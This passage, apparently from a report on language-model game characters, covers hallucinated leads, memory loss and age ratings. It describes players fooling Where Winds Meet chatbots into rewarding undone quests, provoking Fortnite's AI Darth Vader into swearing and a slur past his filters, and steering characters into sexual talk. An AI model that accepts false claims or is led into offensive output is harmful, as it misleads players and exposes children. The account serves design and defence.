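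The loose version of the prompt gave each character a general role and personality. The tight version added detailed rules for behaviour. Mark, for instance, starts out anxious, turns defensive if the player says "you're lying" and becomes cooperative if the player says "we believe you". Ten people played each version for about 30 minutes, without knowing how the two differed. Half started with the tight version. After each session they rated 28 statements from 1 to 5.

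The tight version averaged 4.28 and the loose one 4.07, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = .36). None of the 28 statements showed a reliable difference either. The largest gap was for "I noticed repetitive or unnatural content", which players agreed with more after the tight version (3.43 against 2.57). In their comments, players similarly called the tight version "steady" and "accurate" but sometimes "on-rails", and the loose one "livelier" but sometimes confusing. That gap and the comments are weak evidence at best, but the lack of a reliable difference suggests that a studio shouldn't expect a large improvement from adding pages of rules, at least in a player's first half hour.

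### Different limits for a quest-giver and a suspect

Figueiredo and Elumeze then redesigned the tight prompt to search the background and earlier conversation for relevant facts, and to select only the rules that apply to the character's current state. They compared it with the old tight prompt on 60 scripted messages, 20 for each character. No players took part. GPT-4o, which had also run the characters, scored the replies from 1 to 4.

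| Measure | Old tight prompt | Redesigned prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Variation, all characters | 3.08 | 2.83 |
| Relevance, all characters | 3.28 | 2.93 |
| Freedom from contradictions, all characters | 3.33 | 3.17 |
| Variation, suspects | 3.20 | 2.75 |
| Relevance, suspects | 3.50 | 2.85 |

*Symbolically Scaffolded Play* concludes that the redesign made the interviewer steadier and the suspects less believable. The general idea makes sense. Players rely on the interviewer, who is the quest-giver, for the facts of the case, so one invented lead can waste much of a session. Players in the earlier experiment found the interviewer's consistency reassuring, but they wanted some unpredictability from the suspects, since a suspect who answers every question with the same denial gives them little to work with.

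A suspect still needs strict limits on facts. If the model contradicts Sarah's alibi by mistake, the player may take the error for a planned clue and build a theory on it. Figueiredo and Elumeze suggest giving suspects a fixed alibi, a list of facts they mustn't reveal, and an evasiveness score between 0 and 1 that falls as the player builds rapport. The interviewer gets a similar score for guidance, which rises when the player isn't finding enough evidence, along with rules against adding new facts or revealing spoilers. Sarah could then cry, flirt or change the subject, but she couldn't change where the murder happened. Figueiredo and Elumeze haven't tested this design with players.

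The scores only weakly support the conclusion about roles. The judge rated variation, relevance and contradictions, but not believability. It measured variation by comparing two replies to the same message, but a player normally hears only one. A suspect who gives the same alibi twice would lose points for variation, even though a detective would expect her to repeat it. The scripted messages also can't show whether a character drifts from its role over a long conversation.

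The evidence that the interviewer became steadier is weaker still, because the paper describes the improvement but gives no scores for that role. If the suspects' averages cover Mark and Sarah equally, the interviewer's relevance must have risen from about 2.8 to 3.1. But variation must also have risen, from about 2.8 to 3.0, which doesn't fit the description of a more predictable character. The paper is also inconsistent about the suspects, reporting in one place that both got worse and in another that Sarah hardly changed. A studio can reasonably set different limits for different roles, but it would have to find the right limits by testing them with its own players.

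### When players provoke it

Many off-role replies happen because the player wanted one. Paz and colleagues describe YouTubers who tested the system's limits, asked characters whether they lived in a simulation, or bullied and deceived them for laughs. Others were looking for friendship or romance. A character who discusses her programming gives the first group what they wanted, but the same reply disappoints a player who wanted a friend.

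Players can also have fun with a character who stays in role. The player of Where Winds Meet who convinced the guard Zhao Dali that he had fathered a child needed him to react as a guard would. The trick would have failed if Zhao Dali had explained that he was a chatbot and couldn't have children. Designers can therefore let players lie to characters, tease them and talk nonsense while keeping the characters in role.

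Flatly refusing to respond is a poor way to bring a straying player back to the story. For *Narrative Adherence in LLM driven Games*, five experienced game masters ranked ways of doing this. They preferred offering information, having another character exert influence, and giving actions consequences in the game's world. If a player insists that the mill is a spaceship, Hanna could mention that she saw a light in its window last night, Corin could interrupt to offer the key, or the villagers could start avoiding the player. Twelve people played a Dungeons & Dragons adventure with a system that used these methods, then compared them with a flat refusal at selected moments. Most described the experience as consistent and immersive.

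Whether an off-role reply is a fault depends largely on whether the player asked for it. A player who spends ten minutes persuading Hanna that she lives on a spaceship has little reason to complain when she asks about the engines, but the office worker whom the game mistook for a ship's captain could fairly complain. A program can't always tell these cases apart. It can make both easier to undo by leaving jokes out of the character's long-term memory. Otherwise, Hanna may bring up the spaceship again weeks later, when the player returns with the ring.

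## False statements, forgotten events and tasks wrongly counted as done

Hanna can sound like a village innkeeper and still be wrong about her own village. If she says the mill has a back door, but the game contains only a front one, her line is a hallucination because it conflicts with the game state. In a novel, the same line would simply be true. Characters also conflict with the game state when they forget or contradict earlier events, and when they accept the player's word for something that never happened.

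A lie the writers planned is not a failure. In *Enforcing Narrative Reliability and Epistemic Pacing in LLM-Driven Detective Games*, the suspect, Adrian Gale, has a list of important statements he can make, and the game marks each one as true or false. The player breaks his alibi by selecting two that conflict, such as his claim not to know the victim and a later admission about the kidnapping. If the model makes up an unplanned contradiction, the player may notice it but can't use it, because the game has no matching pair to select.

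### Searching for something that doesn't exist

If someone chatting with Hanna on a website asks whether anyone saw the thief, Hanna might say that the ferryman's widow did, from her cottage on the north shore. The visitor loses a few seconds at most and may enjoy the detail.

In the game, the same sentence looks like a lead. The player might spend 20 minutes walking round the lake, looking for a widow and a cottage that don't exist in the game. Asking Hanna again makes this worse, because the widow is now part of the conversation that the program sends to the model. Hanna will probably add that the cottage has a blue door. Other players can't help, because their Hanna never mentioned a widow.

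Invented promises cause a similar problem. If Hanna offers her horse as an extra reward but the engine pays only the usual 50 coins, a player who did the work for the horse will blame the game.

Players don't catch every false statement. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) asserts that players quickly notice impossible claims about items, errors in the order of events and characters who forget them. That is plausible for anything a player can check, such as what is in their bag, but less plausible for a suspect's account of where he was on Tuesday. The researchers who tested Adrian Gale counted false statements from transcripts because players who didn't know the written story couldn't reliably recognise them.

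### How far grounding helps

*Ontologically Faithful Generation of Non-Player Character Dialogues* (Weir, Thomas and colleagues, 2022) was an early test of grounding with GPT-3. It used 159 dialogues collected from the side quests of The Outer Worlds, a role-playing game, each with an average of 83 facts about the quest and the people, places and creatures in it. The model wrote the next line of a conversation, and people scored 100 lines from each version on a scale from 1 to 4.

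| Who wrote the line | Avoids contradictions | Makes use of background facts |
|---|---|---|
| The game's writers | 3.97 | 3.50 |
| GPT-3 with quest and background facts | 3.97 | 3.25 |
| GPT-3 with quest facts only | 3.90 | 3.03 |
| GPT-3 with neither | 3.69 | 2.76 |

In one quest, a mother begs the player to find her runaway son. The original line says he went into the wilderness and lists the dangers there. Without the quest's facts, GPT-3 wrote that he had chased a kitten into the sewers, which would have sent the player to the wrong place. When GPT-3 had the facts, it contradicted them no more often than the writers did, but used them less.

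The contradiction score only compares each line with the supplied facts, so a character could invent a widow on the north shore and still get full marks if no fact ruled her out. The Outer Worlds came out in 2019, so GPT-3's training data may also have included material about the game. Current models are several generations newer and would probably use the facts better, but they still can't determine that the list of cottages is complete unless the prompt specifies it.

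The test of Adrian Gale, published in September 2026, counted invented places and other false leads. In it, 33 people questioned him for 20 minutes in each of two versions. One used a single model with a long prompt, and the other used the game's tree of facts and the three models that work with it. Critical hallucinations fell from 17.80% of replies in the single-model version to 6.27% in the structured version, where the suspect never confessed too early.

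The structured version is a large improvement, but it still makes two or three false statements over 40 questions, compared with about seven for the other version. Both ran on Llama 3.1 70B, a model from 2024, so a newer model might make fewer false statements even without the added structure. The versions also had different story details, and only the structured one had a board of discovered facts and a series of phases, so the tree may not explain all of the improvement. None of the nine survey questions showed a significant difference between the versions. Players may have missed many of the errors, or the structure may have annoyed them in other ways, since its strict rules sometimes forced revelations into the conversation.

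Grounding works best when the answer has to come from a short list. In *State-Inference-Based Prompting for Natural Language Trading with Game NPCs* (2025), the model playing a merchant had to name one of eight stages of a sale and refer to items by their exact identifiers. A single wrong letter could stop the trade, and so could writing "sleeping_bag_01" instead of "sleeping_bag". The prompt listed each item's identifier, name, quantity and price as structured data. Across six versions of the system, the model invented no stages or item details in nearly 2,900 replies from the selling stages.

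Zero errors in 2,900 replies are still compatible with a true error rate of about one in 1,000. The result also covers only the parts of each reply that the engine reads, so the merchant could name the right sleeping bag at the right price and still falsely claim that a king once slept in it.

### Why characters forget

Mian and colleagues found that language-model characters routinely contradict themselves within a session and fail to carry the story over to the next. Of the 42 papers they reviewed, 26 called hallucination an open problem and 19 said the same of long-term memory. Mian and colleagues think memory may now be a bigger obstacle to believable characters than dialogue.

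The simplest cause of forgetting is that the program stops sending old messages. Suppose a player has 50 exchanges a day with Hanna for 100 days, at 60 tokens each, for a full record of 300,000 tokens. Sending all of it with every message would cost three cents per exchange at GPT-6 Luna's full rate, or $1.50 a day for one player, so most games will leave some of it out.

*Long-Lived Characters, Local Inference* (2026) describes how a character's long memory competes with the current conversation for the limited computing power of the player's own machine. A model can reuse its earlier calculations only up to the first change in the text. If the mill burns down and the program corrects a line near the top of Hanna's memory, the model has to process everything after that line again, which can slow down her next reply.

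Summaries save space by leaving out details. For example, a player might promise to return the ring by market day if Hanna doesn't tell Corin about it. If the summary records only that the player agreed to look for the ring, Hanna may then tell Corin everything. More details are lost each time a summary is itself summarized. If each round keeps 90% of the details and the losses are independent, about 35% remain after ten rounds.

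The alternative is to keep everything and search it for what matters, but a vague message contains few details to search for. For example, "I did what you wanted" could refer to any favour on record.

A search can also find a memory that is out of date. Hanna's store might contain "Corin keeps the mill key" from the first day and "the player bought a key" from the third. If the player asks who has the mill key, the older entry is the closer match, and Hanna sends them to Corin for a key they already have. *Long-Lived Characters, Local Inference* found errors in choosing the right memory and in connecting facts to the events they belonged to.

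A game can avoid much of this trouble by never relying on memory for what is true now. GROMIT, the research system that writes new code during play, builds a fresh description of the scene for every request so that old information can't accumulate. The same approach can work for a character like Hanna. Her memory holds what the player said to her and how she felt about it, while the program checks the game state every time to see who owns the key.

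On October 29, 2026, Studio Atelico opened early access to an engine that it says gives game characters memories that shape their later actions. Creative Bloq's *Atelico AI Engine for Unreal Engine, Godot and Unity* describes the company's video, in which a shopkeeper raises the price of a sword because the same player offered more the day before. In its announcement, the company named no game that uses the engine. The video shows the shopkeeper remembering one fact for one day, which a scripted shop could also do by storing the highest offer as a number. Ian Dean, the article's writer, wondered what would happen if the shopkeeper kept raising the price and the player could never buy the sword.

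### Unearned gifts in Where Winds Meet

Characters that believe false claims can damage a game more than characters that forget, because players may have a reason to lie. Soon after the worldwide release of Where Winds Meet in November 2025, players found that they could talk some of its chatbot characters into treating side tasks as finished. According to PCGamesN, a character might ask for help with some treasure and offer friendship and occasional gifts in return. Players got the thanks and the gifts without doing the task, either by describing it as done or by giving empty replies until the character ended the conversation. GamesRadar+'s *Where Winds Meet players find a way to skip side quests* reported the same methods, though it drew on the PCGamesN article and the same Reddit posts.

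Accounts of the cause differ. Spilled.gg's *Players use Metal Gear Solid dialogue trick to farm rewards* says the chats had no quest conditions behind them, so the model alone determined when the player was rewarded. AllThings.How's *Where Winds Meet AI chat turns NPCs into improv partners* describes a hidden condition for each character. Both could be right if the game checked the condition using only the conversation. At least one character may have been stricter. Space4Games' *Where Winds Meet* claims that a treasure hunter accepts directions only if they match a real marker on the map, though he doesn't require the player to dig anything up.

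Some characters also resisted players' claims of friendship. According to AllThings.How's *Why Qin Caiwei Is So Hard to Befriend in Where Winds Meet*, Qin Caiwei was likely to tell a player who simply declared a friendship that they weren't at that point yet, as she wanted to tell her story first.

The rewards were small, such as one point of musicality or intelligence, some currency or common materials, so a player who cheated mostly just missed a conversation. The friendships also count towards completing certain regions.

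A letter to players on the game's website, *Hearts Unite as the Winds Meet* (2025), discussed fixes to the network, translations and interface, but not the chatbots. It appeared on November 23, around the time the trick was spreading, so the omission may mean little. The developer doesn't appear to have announced a change to the rewards since then, and may have had little reason to because the gifts are so small.

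### Letting the engine decide what has happened

ConsolePCGaming guessed that the studio might put more of these rewards behind inventory checks and quest records. For any reward that matters, the sensible rule is that the model may interpret what the player says and write the character's answer, but the engine decides what has happened. *Long-Lived Characters, Local Inference* starts from a similar premise, and *AI Agent Systems* recommends that characters consult the inventory, the quest records and a log of events instead of relying on free text.

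In Hanna's quest, the engine would apply this condition:

pay 50 coins only if the quest is open, the ring is in the player's inventory and the player is with Hanna

When the player types that they have brought the ring, the model first turns the message into a requested action, giving the ring to Hanna. The engine then checks the quest's condition. If it is met, the engine moves the ring, pays the coins and closes the quest in one step, so the player can't collect the reward twice. The model writes Hanna's reply last, with the result in its prompt.

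| Game state | What the player tells Hanna | What the engine does | How Hanna can reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ring is in the mill | "I already gave it to you." | Finds no ring; changes nothing | She holds out an empty hand |
| The player has the ring | "Here it is." | Moves the ring, pays 50 coins, closes the quest | She thanks them |
| The player has the ring | "The mill was empty." | Receives no request; changes nothing | She believes them and is upset |
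| The quest is closed | "You forgot to pay me." | Finds the payment; changes nothing | She reminds them of the 50 coins |

Hanna can still believe a lie, as she does in the third row, but her belief doesn't change where the ring is. If the model wrote her reply before the check, she might thank the player for a ring that the engine then failed to find. Checking first usually takes two requests to the model, so the player waits longer.

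Promises can follow the same rule. The engine gives the model a list of things Hanna may offer, and she can add one to the deal only by requesting it as an action. If the horse isn't on the list, the request fails and the model has to write another line. A check on the finished text is still useful, because she could mention the horse without making a request.

The rule takes away some of the player's freedom. A player might buy a cheap copper ring and pass it off as the heirloom, or convince Hanna that the thief was starving and that she should let the ring go. A human game master could accept either ending, but the engine would keep the quest open because Hanna doesn't have the heirloom. Developers can add forgiveness as another way to finish, perhaps without the coin reward, but they have to anticipate it and build it.

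Developers who restrict the possible outcomes should be careful not to restrict the player's language too. Square Enix's 2023 preview of The Portopia Serial Murder Case matched typed sentences to the commands of an old detective game. *Enforcing Narrative Reliability and Epistemic Pacing in LLM-Driven Detective Games* notes complaints that it often rejected reasonable wording and left players stuck. Hanna's engine needs one exact condition for the ring, but players should be able to offer it to her in their own words.

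The engine can check who has a missing treasure chest, but some tasks give it nothing to check. The guard Zhao Dali, for example, wants to believe that he might find a wife, and no item in the player's bag can prove that he believes it. A model has to judge whether the player encouraged him, and players will sometimes fool it. The engine can still limit his reward to a trinket and make sure that each player gets it only once.

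### Saving and reloading a conversation

Saving the text of a conversation is easy, since the 300,000 tokens from 100 days with Hanna come to about 1.2 million characters, or just over a megabyte in English. It is much harder to restore a character so that she continues as she would have before the save. Mian and colleagues say a game would have to save her memory, the conversation and the random seed, a number that fixes the model's random choices. Even then, a different version of the model could continue differently from the same save.

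Reloading also gives players another chance. Space4Games warns that identical messages to a character in Where Winds Meet can produce different results, and it advises players to reset the chat and try again. If Hanna has a 20% chance of agreeing to something, a player who makes up to ten attempts has an 89% chance of getting her to agree. A game can prevent this by storing her decision before showing the reply and keeping it after a reload, but players who like to undo mistakes may resent this.

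Updates can also leave characters with outdated memories. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* argues that memories must survive long breaks and changes of model, and that old saves must work with later versions of the game. Suppose an update removes Corin from the village. A programmer can quickly delete him from the list of characters, but Hanna's memories may mention him in hundreds of sentences. Structured records of important events, with identifiers for the people involved, are much easier to update than a written summary.

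### Testing characters who never repeat themselves

When the engine decides outcomes, the most important part of Hanna's quest is easy to test. The player's coins must not increase unless the ring changes hands, whatever anyone says to Hanna, and an ordinary automated test can check that thousands of times.

The character's dialogue needs a different testing method, since no single reply is correct. *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (2026) uses a second model to play a difficult customer who looks for contradictions. This simulated player might be suspicious, impatient or absurd. It sees only what a real player would have seen and can't ask for the character's hidden instructions. Each turn, it writes one message of up to 50 words, choosing whatever seems most likely to cause trouble.

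Such a test finds weaknesses faster than polite conversation does, so its failure rate will probably be higher than the rate in ordinary play. Ruling out rare errors also takes many replies. To be 95% confident that Hanna makes a false promise in fewer than one reply in 10,000, a studio needs about 30,000 replies with no false promises, and it has to repeat the test whenever it changes the model.

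### Characters shared between players

Every system that Mian and colleagues reviewed assumes that one player is talking to the character. In an online game, thousands of people may meet the same Hanna. If she keeps one memory for all of them, a player can falsely tell her that a newcomer is the thief, and she may refuse to serve him. A group of players could teach her a false history of the village in one evening.

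Separate memories avoid this but give each player a different Hanna. When two friends are at her counter together, one might hear that the ring belonged to her mother and the other that it belonged to her aunt. If only one of them hears about the widow on the north shore, they can't tell whether the story is a secret clue or a mistake.

A reasonable compromise is to keep a character's opinions and conversations private to each player and share only events that the engine has confirmed. Hanna can like one player and distrust another, but both will hear about a confirmed event such as the mill burning down. If the designers want rumours to spread, the engine has to store each one as something a particular player said, so that Hanna can repeat it without the game treating it as fact.

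## Offensive content, age ratings and disclosure

A reply can suit the character and agree with the game state but still contain something no studio would publish. Hanna might describe the thief with an ethnic slur without contradicting the game's records. Editors keep such lines out of a scripted game by reading the script before release, but they can't do this for a language-model character because the model generates her lines while the player talks to her.

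### One bad reply in a million

Even if only one reply in a million is offensive, the imagined game with 50 million exchanges a day would produce about 50 offensive replies a day, or about 18,000 a year. A player who has 50 exchanges a day for 100 days would have only a 0.5% chance of getting one. But across the whole game, offensive replies would almost certainly occur every day, and any player who gets one can post a recording.

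A studio can't realistically have people review the replies during play. At ten seconds each, 50 million replies would take about 139,000 hours to read, or more than 17,000 people each working an eight-hour shift. Testing before release is also hard. Ruling out a rate of one offensive reply in a million with 95% confidence takes about three million clean replies, and one person would need around four years of full-time work to read them. A second model can check replies much faster, but it will miss offensive content it doesn't recognise.

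The rate also depends on the players. If one exchange in 1,000 is a deliberate attempt to get an offensive reply, and one attempt in 100 succeeds, those attempts alone produce 500 offensive replies a day. In an online game, other players, including children, may hear these replies. Parents rely on an age rating to describe what a game contains, but unlike scripted lines, which are the same for everyone, the content of a live conversation depends partly on who is talking.

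### Darth Vader in Fortnite

Fortnite is rated Teen in North America, though younger children also play it. Epic Games added a talking Darth Vader to the game on May 16, 2025, and within about an hour and a half players had embarrassed the company.

PC Gamer's *Fortnite added an AI-powered Darth Vader* (2025) reports that the update went live at 7 am US Eastern time. By 8:30, people were sharing a clip in which a streamer swore at Vader and he repeated the swear words while scolding her for vulgarity. About 40 minutes later, another player posted a clip in which an apparently innocent question led Vader to say a homophobic slur. At 11:19, Epic announced that it had fixed the problem.

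Epic said it had released the fix "within 30 minutes of this happening in-game", according to GamesRadar+'s *Fortnite adds a generative AI Darth Vader* (2025). Epic announced the fix nearly three hours after the first clip began to spread, but may have released it well before then. The 30 minutes probably refers to the fix for the swearing. Epic said in a separate reply that it had also fixed the response containing the slur.

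Vader already had three layers of protection at launch. Game File's *AI Darth Vader curses in Fortnite, prompting Epic to rush some clean-up* describes the adjustable safety settings of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, the model that wrote his replies. Epic said it had added system instructions (the permanent part of the prompt) and filters meant to stop replies that broke its community rules or could harm players. Somebody who examined the game's code found bans on romantic and sexual language, politics, negative body image and several other subjects. According to a leak that GamesRadar+ reported, Vader was supposed to "never say or repeat any offensive word", but he repeated one while objecting to it.

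Epic also made Vader leave the squad if a player kept trying to make him break his rules, and that player couldn't recruit him again in the same session. Disney explained that children under 13, or under their country's age of digital consent if it was higher, needed a parent's permission to talk to him. Players could also report anything he said. Having Vader leave the squad fits his character and deters players who want his help in a fight, but it does little to stop somebody who only wants a clip of him breaking his rules, since they need to succeed only once.

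Some of Vader's replies were rude without using profanity. One player said he had asked whether Vader spoke Spanish, and Vader called it "a useful tongue for smugglers and spice-traders". Standing near an officially licensed Jeep, Vader told another player that he saw little purpose in it. Both replies fit the character, whose contempt is entertaining, but that contempt becomes a problem when he directs it at real people or a business partner's product.

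### The complaint over Vader's voice

Three days after Vader's debut, the performers' union SAG-AFTRA filed a charge against Epic's subsidiary Llama Productions with the National Labor Relations Board, the American agency that handles such disputes. In its *Charge Against Employer* (2025), the union accused the company of replacing union members' work on Fortnite with AI-generated voices without notice or a chance to bargain.

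SAG-AFTRA objected on behalf of the living actors who had previously imitated Vader's rhythm and tone in video games, not because of the swearing. The union didn't dispute the right of James Earl Jones's family to license his voice, and its public statement welcomed control over digital replicas by performers and their estates. But the family's consent did not protect the interests of the other actors.

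The board apparently never had to decide the question. Gaming Amigos' *SAG-AFTRA Reportedly Drops Complaint Against Fortnite Over AI Darth Vader Voice* (2025) relayed leakers' claims on July 31 that the union had withdrawn the charge, though neither side had confirmed it. The site suspected a link with a new contract for video game performers, which requires consent and disclosure when companies use AI. The timing makes this plausible. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *New SAG-AFTRA 2025 Interactive Media Agreement Approved by Members* (2025) reports that union members had approved the contract by July 9 with 95% in favour, ending a strike of nearly a year.

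Epic has since hired independent professional actors who agreed to let it base AI voices on their performances. Epic Games' *Publish Islands with LLM Conversations Starting July 30* (2026) announced these voices for 36 Fortnite characters, to be used in "islands", the games that other developers build inside Fortnite. Epic said it would next approach the guilds and the characters' original actors.

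### Sexual conversations and AI Dungeon's filter

Players of Where Winds Meet have also reportedly drawn its chatbot characters into sexual conversations. The reports don't establish how often this happens or how old the players were. Sexual conversations usually develop over many messages, unlike swearing, which can occur in a single reply, so a filter that checks one message at a time may find nothing wrong with the early ones.

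AI Dungeon had a much more serious version of this problem in 2021, when it ran on OpenAI's GPT-3. OpenAI found that some players were generating sexual stories about children, and it told the game's operator, Latitude, to act. Latitude introduced a filter that April, but it soon interrupted harmless stories too. Wired reported complaints that players couldn't mention an "8-year-old laptop" without triggering a warning. Players also objected that Latitude's staff might read private stories the filter flagged.

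A current language model would have little trouble telling a laptop from a child, so filters no longer need to make that mistake. But even an accurate filter raises many false alarms when nearly everything it checks is harmless. Suppose a filter in the game with 50 offensive replies a day catches 99% of them and wrongly blocks one harmless reply in 1,000. It would let through one offensive reply every two days and block about 50,000 harmless replies a day, roughly 1,000 for each offensive one it stopped.

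### What filters and topic limits miss

An input filter checks the player's message before the model receives it. This works against players who openly ask for forbidden content, but it would probably have missed the question that led Vader to a slur, because the question looked harmless. It can also spoil a scene by blocking a player who is just swearing at a villain during a battle.

An output filter is better placed to catch the slur because it checks what the model has written. The simplest kind uses a list of banned words, but it can miss phrases that look innocent in writing and sound rude aloud. PC Gamer mentions evidence that players got Vader to fall for such a joke name. A word list would also allow his remark about Spanish. A filter that uses another language model can judge meaning, but it adds cost and delay. Research offers little help in choosing between these filters, since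 only two of the 42 papers in the survey by Mian and colleagues included a guardrail.

Topic limits are instructions to the model to avoid certain subjects. They are easy to write, but the model may not follow them. GamesRadar+ describes a clip in which Vader discussed romantic partners even though the topic was banned. Limits can also remove much of what makes a character interesting, or make the character useless, as with a murder suspect who can't discuss violence. Vader serves an emperor and turned to evil partly for love, so bans on politics and romance rule out most of his life story.

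Even a pre-written fallback line that people have reviewed can be offensive in context. If Hanna's stock reply is "Aye, true enough" and the player has just made a racist remark, she has agreed with it. A safe line has to work as a reply to almost anything, which makes it dull, and stock replies were already a common complaint in Office Whispers.

Developers usually combine several of these methods, as Epic did. Each added method helps most when it catches messages the others miss. If two filters each miss one offensive reply in 100 and their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss one in 10,000. The second filter adds almost no protection if the same wordplay fools both.

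### Age ratings for conversations nobody has written

Much of the rating system for downloadable games depends on what developers disclose. Anyone who publishes a Fortnite island must obtain a rating through the International Age Rating Coalition (IARC), and Epic Games' *Fortnite Developer Rules* (2026) require them to answer the IARC questionnaire accurately. Steam also uses developers' survey answers to generate ratings for several regional boards.

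A developer can search a script for swearing before answering an age-rating questionnaire. If a model generates the dialogue during play, the developer can only describe what the character is supposed to say and what happened in testing. Rating boards have faced a similar difficulty with online play, and the ESRB, which rates games in North America, has long warned that it doesn't rate what players say to one another. That exemption would be harder to justify for an AI character, because the studio chose the model, wrote the prompt and sells the result as part of the game.

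Epic now has to manage this for characters made by other people. Epic Games' *Bring NPCs to Life with AI-Powered Conversations* (2026) describes an experimental tool for creating AI characters, which Epic released in April 2026. Developers have been able to publish islands that use it since July 30. A character can, for example, give quests or open a city gate once a player persuades it. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite generates the text, and Epic adds its own safety layers.

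Each persona must suit its island's rating, and developers who deliberately design one to get around the safety systems risk an account ban. The general content rules also apply, and they allow occasional mild profanity but no references to alcohol. On a Fortnite island, Hanna, an innkeeper, could sometimes swear mildly but couldn't offer a traveller a beer. Her developer would have to override what the model has learned about inns, because a single mention of ale could break the rules.

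### Steam's rules for live generation

Video Games Chronicle's *Valve has ‘significantly’ rewritten Steam’s rules* reports that the AI questions Valve revised in January 2026 cover a game's store page and marketing as well as the game itself. A separate question asks about images, audio, text and other content generated during play. GosuGamers' *Steam revises AI policy while keeping generative content disclosure intact* lists artwork, sound, narrative and localisation as the form's examples of material that players encounter. In March 2026, Valve's general guide still listed code among the things developers had to disclose, so developers had two slightly different sets of instructions.

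Developers must describe their guardrails for live generation, but those guardrails only have to prevent illegal content. Most of what went wrong in Fortnite was legal, including Vader's swearing, so a studio could meet this requirement and still release a character who swears at children. Another part of the survey covers legal but mature content, and Valve compares the answers with the game before release. Its reviewers can check a scripted scene by playing it, but they will rarely find a one-in-a-million reply in a few hours with a chatbot.

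Valve therefore also relies on players to report problems. They can do so through the Steam Overlay, a menu that opens on top of a running game, and Valve may remove a game if its developers fail to control its output, according to Notebookcheck's *Steam updates AI disclosure form* (2026). After Valve approves a game, developers must contact Steam Support to change their survey answers. A studio that replaces a retired model may need to do this if the new model has different guardrails.

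Valve refuses one kind of live generation altogether, adults-only sexual content, because it considers the legal risks and the risks to customers too great at present. The policy is easy to apply to a game that advertises such content, but it is less clear what Valve would do about a game like Where Winds Meet, where players reportedly got sexual content from characters designed for other purposes.

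### How many games disclose AI

AI disclosures on Steam have become common very quickly. GamesRadar+'s *Valve doesn't want to talk about it*, published on December 1, 2026, gives counts from the tracking site SteamDB.

| Release year | Games released | Games disclosing AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 18,409 | 2,215 | 12% |
| 2025 | 21,170 | 4,677 | 22% |
| 2026 so far | 29,554 | 12,311 | 42% |

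A second tracker, GaugeDB's *Steam games with AI disclosures*, gives almost the same share for 2026 (41.0%). The monthly figures are higher. Matsumoto's Japanese article *About Half of New Steam Games Disclosed Generative AI in October 2026* (2026) reports that 49.9% of that month's new games disclosed AI, up from 1.7% in January 2024. The January 2024 figure is a poor baseline because Valve only began requiring disclosures that month.

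Very few games with an AI disclosure generate anything with AI during play. We Love It's *AI Disclosures* covers 18,364 released games with a disclosure and groups them by what they used AI for. A game can appear in several categories.

| Use of AI | Released games | Share of games disclosing AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2D images | 12,043 | 65.6% |
| Writing, including dialogue | 2,497 | 13.6% |
| Voices | 1,774 | 9.7% |
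| Live generation, such as chatbots and NPC dialogue | 410 | 2.2% |

The 410 games are about one in 380 of all released games in the count. The share is slightly higher among unreleased games that disclose AI, at 3.5% (464 games). Not all of these games have talking characters, because the category also covers other material generated during play.

The true number could still be higher, because the figures rely on developers' own statements. GaugeDB notes that a game without a disclosure may still use AI, as Where Winds Meet did at launch, and that developers can add a disclosure after release.

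Counting games also gives an obscure game the same weight as a hit. Analysts cited by GamesRadar+ found that of 11,127 games, demos and add-ons launched on Steam in one recent month, only about 17% ever had more than ten people playing at once. One popular game with chatbots can therefore expose more people to AI content generated during play than hundreds of small ones.

### Players' speech and emotional attachment

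When a player talks to a character aloud, the game company has a recording of their voice, at least briefly. According to Disney, Epic processed players' audio to generate Vader's replies but did not store the recordings or transcripts. For the newer tool, Epic says it doesn't store players' audio, and Google's cloud service handles the voice interactions. In that statement, Epic doesn't say whether it keeps transcripts.

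Deleting every conversation protects players' privacy but makes complaints harder to investigate. If a child reports that Vader used a slur and nobody kept the conversation, Epic may have no evidence beyond the child's report. Keeping every conversation would help the investigation, but would also raise the same objection as in AI Dungeon, where players didn't want staff reading their stories. A game could save only the last few exchanges, and only when a player files a report.

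There is less evidence about emotional attachment to game characters. Epic Games bans personas that act as a date, romantic partner or other intimate companion, and personas designed to give medical or mental health guidance. The bans reflect the company's worries and aren't evidence that game characters have harmed anyone. Some players do seek friendship or romance, as the YouTube videos of Skyrim conversations showed.

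To study attachment, researchers would have to follow players for months and record whether they sleep less, see their friends less or spend more money than they meant to. They would also have to compare these players with players of scripted romance games such as Love and Deepspace, since people can also become attached to characters whose lines were all written in advance.
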